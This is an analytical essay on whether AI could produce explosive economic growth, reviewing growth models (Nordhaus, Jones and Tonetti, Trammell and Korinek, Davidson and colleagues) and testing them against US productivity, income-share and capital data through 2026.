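Nordhaus's model has a single product, which people can consume or invest, and two inputs, labour and information capital. Labour stands for everything except computing and grows slowly or not at all. Information capital consists of computers, software, communications equipment and related intellectual property. It improves at a fixed rate, and the economy adds to it by investing a constant share of output. The long-run result depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs.

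If the elasticity is below 1, scarce labour limits output. Capital's share of income falls towards zero and output per person eventually stops growing, however fast computers improve. If the elasticity is exactly 1, income shares stay constant and growth settles at a steady rate. With a fixed labour force, a capital share of one third and capital that improves by 10% a year, that rate is 5%. If the elasticity is above 1, firms keep replacing labour, and capital's share of income approaches 100%. Computers can then produce more computers without more workers, and since each generation is also better than the last, the growth rate rises without limit.

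Nordhaus calls this a singularity, but output stays finite at every date because, in the long run, the part of growth that comes from investment increases by 10% a year.

Nordhaus simulated the third case with constant labour, capital that improves by 10% a year and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth became explosive after about 70 years, passing 20% a year when capital's share of income reached roughly 80%. By year 80 wages were growing by 200% a year, although workers' share of total income was approaching zero.

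The wait is long because capital's share moves slowly when the elasticity is only a little above 1. For the share to rise from a third to 80%, effective capital per worker has to increase about 33,000-fold at an elasticity of 1.25, but only 64-fold at an elasticity of 2. If it grew by 15% a year, the share would take 74 years to reach 80% at an elasticity of 1.25, 30 years at 2, and more than 300 years at 1.05. So even if economists showed that the elasticity is above 1, they would need to measure it quite precisely to say when growth would explode.

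Easy substitution in consumption can't produce the same result. Nordhaus imagines consumers who choose between information and handicrafts, both made from the same basic input. If they readily switch to whatever gets cheaper, almost all their spending eventually goes to information, and total growth approaches the growth rate of information but never exceeds it. If information output grows by 20% a year and handicraft output by 1%, total growth is always between the two. The results differ because consumers use information up, whereas firms in the other model invest it to make more information capital.

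### Weak links

Charles Jones, who devised the model of research behind most estimates of AI's feedback, doubts that machines will replace labour so easily. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model production as a set of tasks. A machine can fully replace a person at a given task, but more output from one task is a poor substitute for output from another (they set the elasticity of substitution at 0.3). Scarce output from any one task therefore limits the whole economy, which makes every task a "weak link".

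Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 and AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks worth 2% of output, about software's share of US GDP. If all other inputs stay fixed, output rises to 1 ÷ 0.98 of its old level, a gain of about 2%. If the tasks are worth 30% of output, output rises to 1 ÷ 0.7, a gain of 43%. The following table shows other cases from the same standard production function, with output as a multiple of its original level.

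| Elasticity between tasks | Tasks worth 2% of output | Tasks worth 30% | Tasks worth 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.01 | 1.17 | 1.48 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.43 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.08 | 4.2 | 39 |

The gains are larger if the people who used to do these tasks move to the remaining ones. In an economy that runs only on labour, with an elasticity of 0.5, output in the 30% case would then roughly double instead of rising by 43%.

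Computers seem to fit this pattern. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones as saying that a desktop machine has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. Jones and Tonetti also note that computers' share of income in US private business has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, as one would expect if cheap computing can't easily replace other inputs. Their choice of 0.3 for the elasticity between tasks rests mainly on studies of substitution between capital and labour, most of which find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than these estimates, because the studies also capture firms' ability to switch a task from people to machines.

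The switch of tasks from people to machines is central to Jones and Tonetti's account of past growth. A firm automates a task when a machine becomes as cheap as a worker, so it gains almost nothing at first. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people, by at least 3 percentage points a year in Jones and Tonetti's estimate. If machines had kept improving but had never taken over any task that people did in 1950, US private business would have lost 87% of its growth in total factor productivity between 1950 and 2023.

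Jones and Tonetti then project this process forward, assuming that machines also take over some of the search for new ideas. If AI continues the historical pattern of the private business sector, growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, projected income becomes infinite around 2060, once machines have taken over the last weak links.

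These dates are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary, and they measured which tasks firms had automated in each year by asking ChatGPT's research tool, which they call "heroic". *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) reports that an earlier version of Jones and Tonetti's paper suggested output would be 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion might become detectable after 2100. Coey thinks weak links are the main reason economists expect so much less from AI than people in the industry do.

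### How fast the remaining tasks would have to disappear

Weak links are compatible with Nordhaus's condition for an explosion. His elasticity measures how easily capital replaces labour, while Jones and Tonetti's measures how easily one task replaces another. If machines could do every task, capital would replace labour perfectly even if no task could replace another. An elasticity estimated while people still do much of the work therefore can't rule out an explosion after they stop.

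The disagreement is therefore largely about how quickly machines take over people's work. Trammell and Korinek show that if firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, output grows exponentially, because the same number of people concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. Their formula gives the fraction firms must automate each year to reach a given growth rate, assuming machines are plentiful and all tasks matter equally.

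| Growth of output per year | Share of remaining human tasks automated each year, elasticity 0.3 | The same, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 20% | 12% | 9% |
| 30% | 17% | 12% |

At an elasticity of 0.3, growth of 30% a year requires automation about 12 times as fast as growth of 2% does. After ten years at that pace, people would do only about 16% of the tasks they did at the start. Weak links are therefore compatible with explosive growth only if AI spreads very fast to new kinds of work, because getting better at work it already does would add little.

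Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects this to take a long time because growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. For example, a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Some AI researchers would reply that deciding what to do is just another task that AI is learning. Trammell and Korinek similarly argue that although the economy keeps inventing new jobs, people have a finite set of abilities, and machines with all of those abilities could do the new jobs too.

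### Automating production and automating research

Machines could take over producing goods, searching for better technology, or both. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production would raise growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions, while the effect of automating only the search for better technology is uncertain.

If machines can do every job in production, they can also build more machines. Suppose that each year they produce output worth half their own value, the economy invests half of that output in new machines, and 5% of the machines wear out. The stock of machines then grows by 20% a year even if the technology never improves. If machines also become more productive, the growth rate itself keeps rising. Trammell and Korinek show that under the usual assumptions about preferences, even if people save less as they get richer, saving can't fall fast enough to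 stop this.

This process does not require robots to get cheaper. If wages keep rising while the cost of a robot stays the same, robots eventually cost less than workers. Trammell and Korinek conclude that rapid growth will probably come at some point, whether or not there is any sign of it in current data, but they don't say when.

In most of these models, capital's share of income rises towards 100%, so a rising share is a natural sign to look for. The one exception is when machines build machines without human help, but consumer goods need both labour and capital, with an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1. Growth can then explode while labour's share stays constant in the production of those goods. Trammell and Korinek consider this a special case because it depends on that exact elasticity, but it means a flat capital share would not strictly rule out an explosion.

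Research is more complicated because ideas get harder to find. In Jones's model, a research workforce made of machines grows with output, and output grows with technology. If production still depends on human labour, progress speeds up without population growth only when λ/β, the return to research, exceeds 1. Trammell and Korinek cite a study that estimates this return at about a third for the whole US economy. Another study argues that average researchers have become less able as more people entered research, and that without this decline the return would be about 0.6. Copies of one excellent AI system would avoid the decline, but a return of 0.6 is still below 1.

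With a return of a third, automating research alone would raise long-run growth in technology from a third of the rate of population growth to half of it. Growth could still surge temporarily by a large amount. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about ten million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months. However, the calculation assumes that a brain performs 10^15 operations per second. At Nordhaus's upper figure of 10^18, the chips could run only about ten thousand virtual researchers.

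Competition could limit automated research, as could the need to run some experiments one after another. Companies invest in research because an invention earns profits until a better one replaces it. If inventions came fast enough, those profits might end before they covered the cost of the research. On the other hand, a large AI system may be able to combine more ideas than any one person can hold in mind, which would make discoveries easier.

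Automating production makes the condition for research far easier to meet. When output can be invested in capital that does research, the return to research only has to exceed 1 − α, where α is the elasticity of output with respect to capital. If α is a third, roughly its current value, the return must exceed 0.67. If machines do all the work in production and land earns 5% of income, α is 0.95 and the return must exceed only 0.05. The estimated return of a third is too low in the first case but well above the threshold in the second. In the second case the model predicts a finite-time singularity, which Nordhaus's model never does.

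### Sectors that speed one another up

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this argument to an economy with several research sectors. Better software helps engineers design chips, better chips run more AI researchers, and both raise output, which pays for more research.

To see how these links combine, suppose in an invented example that a 1% improvement in either software or hardware raises the pace of research in its own sector by 0.6% and in the other by 0.5%. If only one of them improves, each 1% gain raises the pace of research in that sector by less than 1%, so growth slows down. But if both improve by 1%, the pace in each sector rises by 1.1%. This combined strength of 1.1 is above the threshold of 1, so growth speeds up in both sectors, but the singularity can still be many years away because 1.1 is so close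 to the threshold.

Software and hardware gains each have to speed up research in the other. If software gains sped up hardware research by 0.5% but hardware gains sped up software research by only 0.1%, the combined strength would be 0.6 + √(0.5 × 0.1), or about 0.82, and growth would slow. Testing sectors one at a time can therefore miss an explosion, but showing that AI helps in many sectors isn't enough to predict one.

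*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a plain-language summary by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, reports that growth would become explosive once AI automated 13% of tasks in every sector. Automating 8% would double the steady growth rate. A task in hardware research counts about ten times as much as a task in the production of final goods, because ideas for better chips have historically been easier to find than ideas elsewhere. In another simulation, AI automates all software research and 5% of tasks in the other sectors, and a singularity follows within six years.

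This result assumes that AI can already do all of software research, which the evidence from AI laboratories does not support yet. It also assumes an elasticity of substitution between tasks of exactly 1, which rules out weak links. The second assumption matters a great deal. Suppose AI labour on 5% of an economy's tasks becomes a million times more abundant and nothing else changes. With an elasticity of 1, output doubles, and another millionfold increase doubles it again. With an elasticity of 0.5, output rises by about 5%, and further increases in AI labour on those tasks add almost nothing.

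Davidson and colleagues concede that such bottlenecks are important and call their result "a statement about possibility". They show that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough to offset the bottlenecks. This puts them quite close to Jones and Tonetti, whose faster projection also ends in an explosion. But the share of tasks that AI does then has to keep rising, so passing 13% would not be enough by itself.

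The six-year figure probably also understates delays. Software research could speed up within months, while a new chip factory takes years to build. If hardware responded slowly, its contribution to software progress would arrive late, even if it were eventually as large as the model assumes.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI research could also accelerate without raising output much if AI's narrow capabilities improved much faster than its broad ones. Cunningham and colleagues call capabilities narrow if they help to find better algorithms. Suppose these double every few months, so that AI designs ever better training methods and writes ever faster code. A hospital would still treat about as many patients as before unless the resulting systems also got better at examining patients, moving equipment and dealing with families. With weak links, even unlimited narrow capabilities would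 add only a few percent to output if the tasks they cover make up a few percent of the economy.

A lack of data may limit the gains in broad capabilities from better algorithms, even though the same training methods serve many purposes. A computer can check millions of programs and proofs, but nobody has recorded most of what people learn in their jobs. Trammell and Korinek suggest that further progress may depend on collecting such knowledge, which comes from economic activity. In that case, the supply of data would grow with output, and an AI system could not overcome the shortage by reasoning alone.

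The distinction also affects how companies fund an acceleration. They earn most of their revenue from customers outside AI research, so revenue depends mainly on broad capabilities. A laboratory with excellent narrow AI could keep improving its algorithms on the chips it has, but it might not earn enough from customers to buy many more. Investors could cover the difference for some time. Cunningham and colleagues list the strength of this economic feedback among the things researchers still have to estimate.

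### Objections and replies

Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine objections to explosive growth and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive. They found explosive growth plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, but thought nobody should be highly confident of it. Their main open questions included regulation, physical bottlenecks and the speed of automation.

**Regulation.** Governments could restrict the training of AI systems, or reserve work in fields such as medicine and law for people. The usual reply is that the gains would be too large to give up, especially if rival countries took them. If one country's economy grew by 20% a year and its neighbour's by 2%, the first would grow about fivefold relative to the second in a decade. This reply is weaker if the leading countries agree on common limits or if voters fear the technology more than they want the income. Governments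 have held back useful technologies before, including nuclear power, but none that promised growth on this scale.

Rules that protect only some jobs would limit growth less than they seem to. Suppose the law reserved a tenth of today's human tasks for people, and workers from all other tasks moved into those. With an elasticity of 0.3 and unlimited machines, output could still rise about 27-fold, enough for 12 years of growth at 30% a year. To prevent explosive growth altogether, regulators would have to protect most human work or slow the building of machines.

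**Physical inputs.** An economy needs land, energy and minerals, and AI can't produce more land. Trammell and Korinek reply that natural resources earn less than 5% of income, and that this share isn't noticeably rising. Even with a fixed supply of land, automation raises growth more than tenfold in their model, for instance from 1.5% to 20% a year. Energy use also seems able to grow a lot. People use less than one five-thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the Earth, so energy use could grow by 30% a year for about 32 years before it matched the total.

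Nordhaus adds that the need for resources can fall as fast as production rises. Computing now takes about ten trillion times less power per operation than it did on ENIAC, a 1940s computer. This example is less convincing for the rest of the economy, because a house or a meal can't shrink the way a transistor can.

The speed of growth is a bigger problem for these replies than the total stock of resources. In studies that Trammell and Korinek cite, other inputs replace energy poorly in the short run but much better over longer periods. Growth of 30% a year leaves little time to adjust, so the short-run figures may apply. A shortage of power plants, mines and factories could then hold growth well below 30% for years, even though the planet has enough energy and metal for an economy many times larger.

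Firms took decades to reorganize around earlier technologies such as electricity, so they may also be slow to adopt AI. Nordhaus replies that AI is different because earlier technologies made workers more productive, while advanced AI would replace them. Going from two pilots to one doubles a flight crew's productivity, but going from one to none removes the need for labour. A firm might also be able to instruct an AI worker as it would a new employee, without redesigning its whole operation.

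Whether slow adoption would prevent explosive growth depends on the source of the growth. If AI allows a single tenfold rise in output, growth averages 26% a year when adoption takes ten years, but only 8% when it takes thirty. Slow adoption could therefore keep growth from a one-time gain below every published threshold. But if machines build more machines and growth feeds on itself, slow adoption delays the explosion without preventing it.

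Some services may keep their value only when a person provides them. Nordhaus mentions reading bedtime stories to children and choosing presidential candidates, and Trammell and Korinek cite childcare, sport, the arts and religion. Better AI would not remove these weak links, because customers want a person however good the machine's work is. If people spent a growing part of their income on such services, measured growth would slow, as in Trammell's string quartet example. Trammell and Korinek point out that people still spend money on horses and sailboats long after engines replaced them, but that economic theory can't predict how much people would pay for human company once machines are capable.

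## Looking for signs in productivity, income shares and capital

If machines were starting to replace people throughout the economy, some national statistics should change well before growth reached 20% a year. Nordhaus used his growth model to identify them, and in 2017 he checked six against US data. He judged two weakly positive, three negative and one ambiguous.

Nordhaus's first draft, from 2015, included tests of capital goods prices and wages. If a singularity were approaching, capital goods prices should fall ever faster relative to wages, and wages should rise ever faster. Instead, between the 1990s and the years after 2000, the yearly fall in capital goods prices relative to wages slowed from 1.5% to 0.5%, and real pay growth in private business slowed from 2.6% to 1.5%. The 2017 draft replaced these two tests with one on how easily capital replaces labour and one on productivity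 growth that the statistics miss, and the article published in 2021 kept that list. In its introduction, which the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024) reprints, Nordhaus calls the conclusion that the singularity is not near "tentative" and says the tests "can give early warning signs".

### How easily capital replaces labour

In Nordhaus's model, growth explodes only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1. Economists infer this elasticity from how income shares change as capital accumulates, because they can't observe it. Suppose capital earns 40% of income and effective capital per worker doubles. Capital's share then rises to 43% if the elasticity is 1.25, and falls to 36% if it is 0.8.

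The estimates Nordhaus reviewed of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour range from about 0.7 to 1.25. His own estimate, from data on US non-farm business for 1948–2014, was 1.08 if he assumed that technology had improved capital and labour equally, and 0.66 if he let it favour one of them at a steady rate. In his model the first figure eventually produces an explosion and the second stagnation, so he called this test ambiguous.

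Lawrence (2015), in *Recent Declines in Labor's Share in US Income*, shows how the same data can support the lower figure. He argues that technology made workers more effective so quickly that effective capital fell relative to effective labour in the industries behind most of the decline in labour's share. If capital became relatively scarce and was a poor substitute for labour, capital's share would rise. More investment would then raise labour's share, the opposite of what happens in Nordhaus's explosion.

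Nordhaus also calculated elasticities for particular kinds of information capital by comparing changes in their share of the capital stock with changes in their price. Most were above 1 for 1929–2015, but those for computers and communications equipment were each only 0.6 after 2000. These elasticities measure how readily computers replace other capital, not how readily they replace workers.

### Productivity growth

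An explosion would make output grow much faster than labour and capital together. Nordhaus tested for this with estimates of US total factor productivity for each decade since 1890. Productivity growth rose to a peak in the 1950s and then fell, averaging 1.0% a year in 2000–2014. He judged the test clearly negative, but noted that a rise would not have proved much, because many things besides computers can raise productivity.

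Growth has picked up since then. Output per hour in US business outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Over the year to that quarter, it rose by 2.4%. Since late 2019 it has grown by 2.3% a year, up from 1.5% in the previous business cycle and close to the average of 2.2% since 1947.

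Output per hour can also rise because workers have more equipment. Total factor productivity, which excludes that effect, grew by only 0.8% in 2025, and its growth had slowed for two years in a row, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026).

Growth figures for single quarters are a poor guide because revisions can be large. The bureau first put growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 3.6%, then raised the figure to 4.9% a month later. In January 2026 it had also reported 4.9% for the third quarter of 2025, according to The Productivity Institute's *Q3 2025 US productivity rebounds*. It must have since lowered the 2025 figure, because it now describes the 2026 figure as the highest in six years.

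### Capital's share of income

In Nordhaus's model, capital's share of income approaches 100% as machines take over production. He tested for a rising share in US data from 1948 to 2015, counting all income other than pay and benefits as capital's. The share rose by about 0.2 percentage points a year after 1990 and by almost 0.5 points a year after 2000, so he judged the test positive.

The rise in capital's share has other possible causes. Nordhaus's measure includes depreciation, mineral royalties and the earnings of the self-employed, and he cites economists who attribute much of the increase to housing or measurement error. Firms can also increase capital's share without replacing workers, by raising prices and keeping the extra profit.

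Nordhaus then asked when capital's share would be high enough for an explosion. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year once the share passes 80%. The share was about 40% in 2015, and at 0.47 points a year it would take 85 years, until 2100, to reach 80%. He put the uncertainty at 20 years either way, depending on which years he used to fit the trend. That range seems too narrow, since his own figure of 0.2 points a year since 1990 would imply 200 years.

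A straight line is a poor guide here because the share would rise faster and faster in an explosion. If the yearly increase started at 0.47 points and grew by 5% a year, the share would reach 80% in 34 years, or in 24 years if the increase grew by 10% a year. These paths would be hard to tell apart early on. After ten years the share would have risen by 4.7 points on the straight line and by 5.9 points with 5% growth in the yearly increase, a difference that a recession or a data revision could hide. Straight-line extrapolation would also have failed in 2000, because the trend up to then sloped slightly downwards and so implied that the share would never reach 80%.

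The share of output that does not go to workers has kept rising. In the third quarter of 2026, workers received 52.7% of output in US business outside farming, the lowest share since the Bureau of Labor Statistics' records began in 1947, which left 47.3% for everyone else. Nordhaus's line gives about 45% for 2026, but he fitted it to the whole economy, so the gap is not good evidence of acceleration. If the share rose from 47.3% at the old pace, it would reach 80% in about 70 years, close to his original date.

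Wage growth is not accelerating, whereas it does in Nordhaus's simulation. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, real hourly pay rose by 0.7%, while profit per unit of output at non-financial companies rose by 18.7%. This could mean automation is starting to weaken workers' bargaining position, but a rise in profit margins unrelated to automation would produce the same pattern.

### The capital-output ratio

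Nordhaus expected capital, adjusted for quality, to grow faster and faster relative to output. He divided stocks of private capital by business output for 1960–2012. The ratio for all private capital fell slowly. The ratio for information capital rose, but at a slowing rate. For software, the ratio grew 18.2% a year before 1990 and only 3.2% a year after 2000. He judged the test negative.

The ratio of capital to output is probably the least useful of the six tests, because a real explosion could lower it. The ratio may rise at first, if some kinds of capital multiply before automation raises output much, but it would fall later as each unit of capital produced more and more. *Tracking the economic singularity*, a set of indicators that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates every month, leaves the test out for this reason.

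Nordhaus's equations support the lab's decision. In the late stage of his model, output is proportional to effective capital, so the ratio of capital to output would stop rising if statisticians adjusted fully for better machines. If they made no adjustment, the ratio would fall by about 10% a year, the rate at which machines improve. Recessions also affect the ratio, since output drops while the machines remain.

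### The share of information capital

As an explosion approaches, computers and software should also make up a growing share of the capital stock. Nordhaus used official estimates of the cost of replacing all private fixed assets at current prices.

| Share of private fixed assets | 1960 | 1990 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information processing equipment | 1.8% | 4.5% | 3.7% |
| Software, research and other intellectual property | 2.8% | 4.6% | 6.4% |
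| Total | 4.6% | 9.1% | 10.1% |

He judged this test positive but slow, since information capital would need more than a century to reach 80% of the stock (about 137 years at the total's average growth rate for 1960–2012). But the 80% threshold doesn't really apply here, because it refers to capital's share of income and comes from a simulation in which all capital is information capital. The model gives no threshold for the share of computers and software in a stock that also contains houses and lorries.

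Price changes also complicate this test. If a country doubles its number of computers while their price halves, computers' share of the capital stock stays the same. A rise in building costs lowers that share even if firms install as many computers as before. The intellectual property total also includes films and drug research.

According to more recent data from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, information equipment's share of business equipment had recovered by July 2026 to a level last seen in the early 2000s, and software and research still made up a growing share of business assets. But the services provided by all capital in US nonfarm business grew by only 2.7% in 2025. That figure would be many times higher in an economy where machines were rapidly building more machines.

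### Productivity growth that the statistics miss

Finally, Nordhaus tests whether an acceleration has already begun but doesn't show up in official figures. Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, had argued that the statistics missed much of what Silicon Valley produced.

Nordhaus found that businesses bought 77% of information technology in 2002. If statisticians underestimate how much these purchases improve, the gain shows up in the buyers' measured productivity. Suppose an airline buys software that is far better than the figures indicate, and it can then fly more passengers with the same planes and staff. Its output rises while its recorded inputs hardly change, so its measured productivity jumps. A large hidden improvement in computing should therefore make measured productivity accelerate in many industries that use computers.

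Nordhaus found no general acceleration in productivity growth in data for 1987–2014. Productivity grew fastest in computer and electronics manufacturing, at 7.6% a year, followed by air transport at 2.7%. The test works best for industries whose output is easy to count, such as steel. A hospital or a bank might have improved a great deal without its measured productivity rising. Better management or deregulation could also raise productivity in these industries without any help from computers.

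That leaves the information technology that consumers buy, which was about 2.5% of GDP. As an upper bound, Nordhaus supposed that statisticians underestimate its productivity growth by 10 percentage points a year. He wrote that this would make measured total growth 0.025% a year too low, but 10% of 2.5% is 0.25%, so he seems to have misplaced a decimal point. An error of a quarter of a point matters when productivity grows by 1% a year, but it couldn't hide growth of 20%.

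The Stanford tracker leaves this test out for now because nobody regularly publishes estimates of the missing growth. The lab plans to add an estimate from its GDP-B project.

### What consumers buy when prices fall

Nordhaus tested consumer spending separately. His 2015 draft treated a shift in spending towards fast-improving goods as another route to a singularity, but he had dropped that claim by 2017.

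Spending has mostly shifted away from categories whose relative prices fell. Over 1929–2012, a category whose relative price fell by 10% typically lost about 4.5% of its share, for example going from 10% of all spending to 9.55%. This pattern was strongest between 1948 and 1969, almost disappeared in the next two decades and reversed after 1990, though the reversal was not statistically significant.

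In information technology, too, falling prices can accompany either a rising or a shrinking share of spending. Between 1990 and 2012, the relative price of information equipment fell by about 21% a year and its share of spending grew, while video equipment got cheaper by 11% a year and its share shrank.

The resulting small drag on total growth comes mostly from motor fuel. In the 2015 draft, Nordhaus calculated the drag for 12 categories with reliable prices and got 0.098 points with motor fuel and 0.015 without it. People keep buying about as much fuel when its price changes, so its share of spending rises and falls with the price. The test is therefore weak evidence of how consumers would respond to cheap AI.

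### How the Stanford tracker scores its indicators

The Stanford tracker has 12 indicators, three of which come from Nordhaus's six tests. It also tracks the growth of output, energy use and electricity generation, as well as real interest rates, which should rise if people expect to be much richer.

Its most original addition is a measure of capital's share across a product's whole supply chain. Suppose a factory sells a phone for $100. It spends $60 on parts, pays its workers $20 and keeps $20 for its owners, so capital gets half of the $40 of value the factory adds. But if the parts maker pays $40 of its $60 in wages and keeps the other $20 for its owners, capital gets only $40 of the phone's $100 price, or 40%. A figure of 100% would mean that machines made the product and all its parts without human labour. The lab tracks this share for electronics and for the industry where it is highest.

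To score an indicator, the lab fits a straight trend to data from about 1997 to 2019 and measures how long departures from the trend usually last. It then simulates thousands of paths after 2019, assuming the indicator stays around its 2010 trend level. If the latest one-year average is higher than 95% of the simulated values, the lab calls it strong evidence of a transformation. An average higher than 80% to 95% of them is mild evidence, one in the bottom 20% is contradictory evidence, and anything else is neutral.

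| Indicator | Nordhaus, 2015 | Nordhaus, 2017 | Stanford, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution of capital for labour | – | Ambiguous | – |
| Productivity growth | Negative | Negative | Neutral on both measures |
| Capital's share of income | Positive | Positive | Strong |
| Capital-output ratio | Negative | Negative | – |
| Share of information capital | Positive | Positive | Strong on one measure, mild on two |
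| Productivity growth the statistics miss | – | Negative | – |
| Capital goods prices | Negative | – | – |
| Wages | Negative | – | – |
| Output growth | – | – | Neutral |
| Capital's share through the supply chain | – | – | Neutral on both measures |
| Real interest rates | – | – | Mild |
| Energy use | – | – | Neutral |
| Electricity generation | – | – | Mild |

The lab found strong evidence on two indicators, mild evidence on four and neutral evidence on six, and it sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". An earlier version of the tracker scored interest rates as neutral.

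The two strong verdicts are weaker than they sound, because the lab compares each indicator with its 2010 level. A share that has risen by half a point every year since 1997 would now be eight points above its 2010 level and could score as strong evidence without any acceleration. The lab chose this rule so that long trends would count. But it notes that both strong indicators, capital's share and the share of software and research, are continuing their historical upward trends. Those trends began long before firms used modern AI.

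Some high scores would also occur by chance. If nothing had changed since 2010, each indicator would have a 20% chance of scoring mild or strong, so on average 2.4 of the 12 would do so. Six did, which would be unlikely if the 12 indicators were independent, but three of those six measure information capital and probably move together.

A strong score shows only that an indicator is unusually high by the standards of the past few decades, and an explosion may still be far off. Productivity growth of 5% a year would probably get a strong score, although it is a quarter of Nordhaus's threshold.

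### Did AI raise productivity in 2025?

Erik Brynjolfsson, the economist who directs the Stanford lab, estimated that US productivity rose by 2.7% in 2025 and argued that the effect of AI was beginning to appear in the figures. Sceptics dispute both the size of the rise and its cause.

The official figure is lower. Average output per hour rose by 2.1% from 2024 to 2025, according to the March revision, as reported by the trade publication FloorDaily in *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026). Comparing only the last quarters of the two years gives 2.5%, so part of the gap may come from the choice of period. Growth was 2.0% in 2023 and 3.0% in 2024, according to a summary on the website of the exchange operator CME Group, which is based on the slightly earlier first estimate. Productivity therefore grew more slowly in 2025 than in 2024, even though firms were using more AI.

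Total factor productivity accounted for only about 0.8 points of the 2025 rise. The remaining 1.3 points or so came from more capital per hour worked, including AI equipment, and a more skilled workforce.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that productivity rose in 35 of 46 trade industries but in only 15 of 30 selected service industries. If AI in offices had been the main cause, one would expect gains to be at least as common in services as in shops and warehouses. This is weak evidence, because the bureau did not select industries by how much AI they use. Productivity grew at an annual rate of just 0.3% in the first half of the year and then jumped. This timing looks more like the effect of tariffs and swings in trade than of a technology that spreads gradually.

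Brynjolfsson's best reply is his long-held argument that firms have to reorganize around a new technology before they benefit from it, so early gains would understate later ones. Productivity growth rose to 2.9% over the year to the first quarter of 2026, which The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* calls a revival, but it was back to 2.4% by the third quarter. AI may well have contributed, but national totals can't show how much. Even if AI had caused all of Brynjolfsson's 2.7%, that would be less than a seventh of the growth rate that Nordhaus's threshold requires.

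### Whether the signs would appear in time

A more basic objection is that these figures might look normal until an explosion has almost begun. Suppose AI can do only a few jobs well until a new generation of systems can do nearly all of them. Just before those systems arrive, productivity, income shares and wages would be on their old trends, and extrapolating those trends would not predict the explosion.

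Nordhaus's model rules this out because, as Robin Hanson remarks in *Failed Singularity Model*, it assumes a constant rate of innovation. In the model, capital's share of income rises slowly for decades. A rough reconstruction of his simulation suggests that the share passes 50% about 30 years before growth passes 20%. Negative results are therefore good evidence against a slow explosion of that kind, but much weaker evidence against a sudden one.

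Capital's share of income could fall for years before it rises. If people still do some essential tasks, the share of income going to machines can fall as they become very cheap, as it has for computers in US business since 2000. Capital's share might rise steeply only when machines take over the last of those tasks, so an analyst who waited for a steady increase would get no warning.

The forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* asks whether Nordhaus's tests are a good check on predictions of when advanced AI will arrive. They are at best an indirect check, because the predictions are about what machines will be able to do and the tests measure how firms have already used them.

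Defenders of the tests can reply that some indicators have to move early. Even if the software appeared overnight, firms would need chips, buildings and electricity before AI could do most of the economy's work. Information capital and power generation should therefore rise before output, and the Stanford tracker already shows some movement in both.

That reply is only partly convincing, because the same indicators rise in ordinary investment booms. Information equipment made up as large a share of business equipment in the early 2000s, after the dot-com boom, and productivity growth then slowed. So a rise in these indicators is weak evidence that an explosion is coming, while a lack of movement would be better evidence that one is not close. Capital's share through the electronics supply chain is a more specific indicator, since it can approach 100% only if machines build machines with hardly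 any human labour. Higher profits at chip makers could also raise this share somewhat, but so far it has been flat or falling slightly.

Official figures also arrive late. Nordhaus's 2017 draft used capital stock data that ended in 2012. A delay of a few years would hardly matter if growth took 30 years to accelerate, but if it took three, growth might pass the threshold before the capital stock figures showed any sign of it.

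## Comparing the claims with the long history of growth and technology

A rise in world growth from 3% to 30% a year would be a tenfold acceleration, and growth has sped up that much before. *Hyperbolic growth*, an essay that uses the economist Brad DeLong's estimates, lists how long each doubling of world output took from the year 0 to 1975: about 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The 200-year doubling ended in 1765 and the 15-year doubling in 1975, so growth became about 13 times as fast in two centuries. Forecasts of explosive growth from AI usually need a similar increase within a few decades, which has no precedent in these figures. The doubling after 1975 took 20 years, so doubling times have also stopped getting shorter.

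### More people, more ideas, more people

Growth is hyperbolic when the growth rate rises with the size of whatever is growing. In the strict version, an economy's growth rate doubles when its size doubles. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds roughly this pattern in DeLong's data.

The economist Michael Kremer (1993) proposed a two-step explanation for why population growth sped up over most of history. First, each person has a small chance of having a useful idea that everyone can then use, so a larger population improves technology faster. Second, most people lived close to subsistence, so better technology led to more people and hardly raised incomes. Together, these steps make the population's growth rate proportional to its size. If a world of 100 million people grows by 0.05% a year, a world of 200 million grows by 0.1%.

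Part of the historical record fits well with the idea that population growth speeds up in proportion to population. In Kremer's table, population rose 2.7-fold between 1700 and 1900, from 610 million to 1.6 billion, and its growth rate rose 2.5-fold, from 0.33% to 0.83% a year. But the table also shows no growth in the first half of the 17th century and a decline in the 14th century, during which the Black Death struck.

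Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By 1500, Eurasia and Africa had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by size. This supports the mechanism more directly than a curve does. But there are few such regions, and the larger ones also had more plants and animals to domesticate.

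### The population forecast for November 2026

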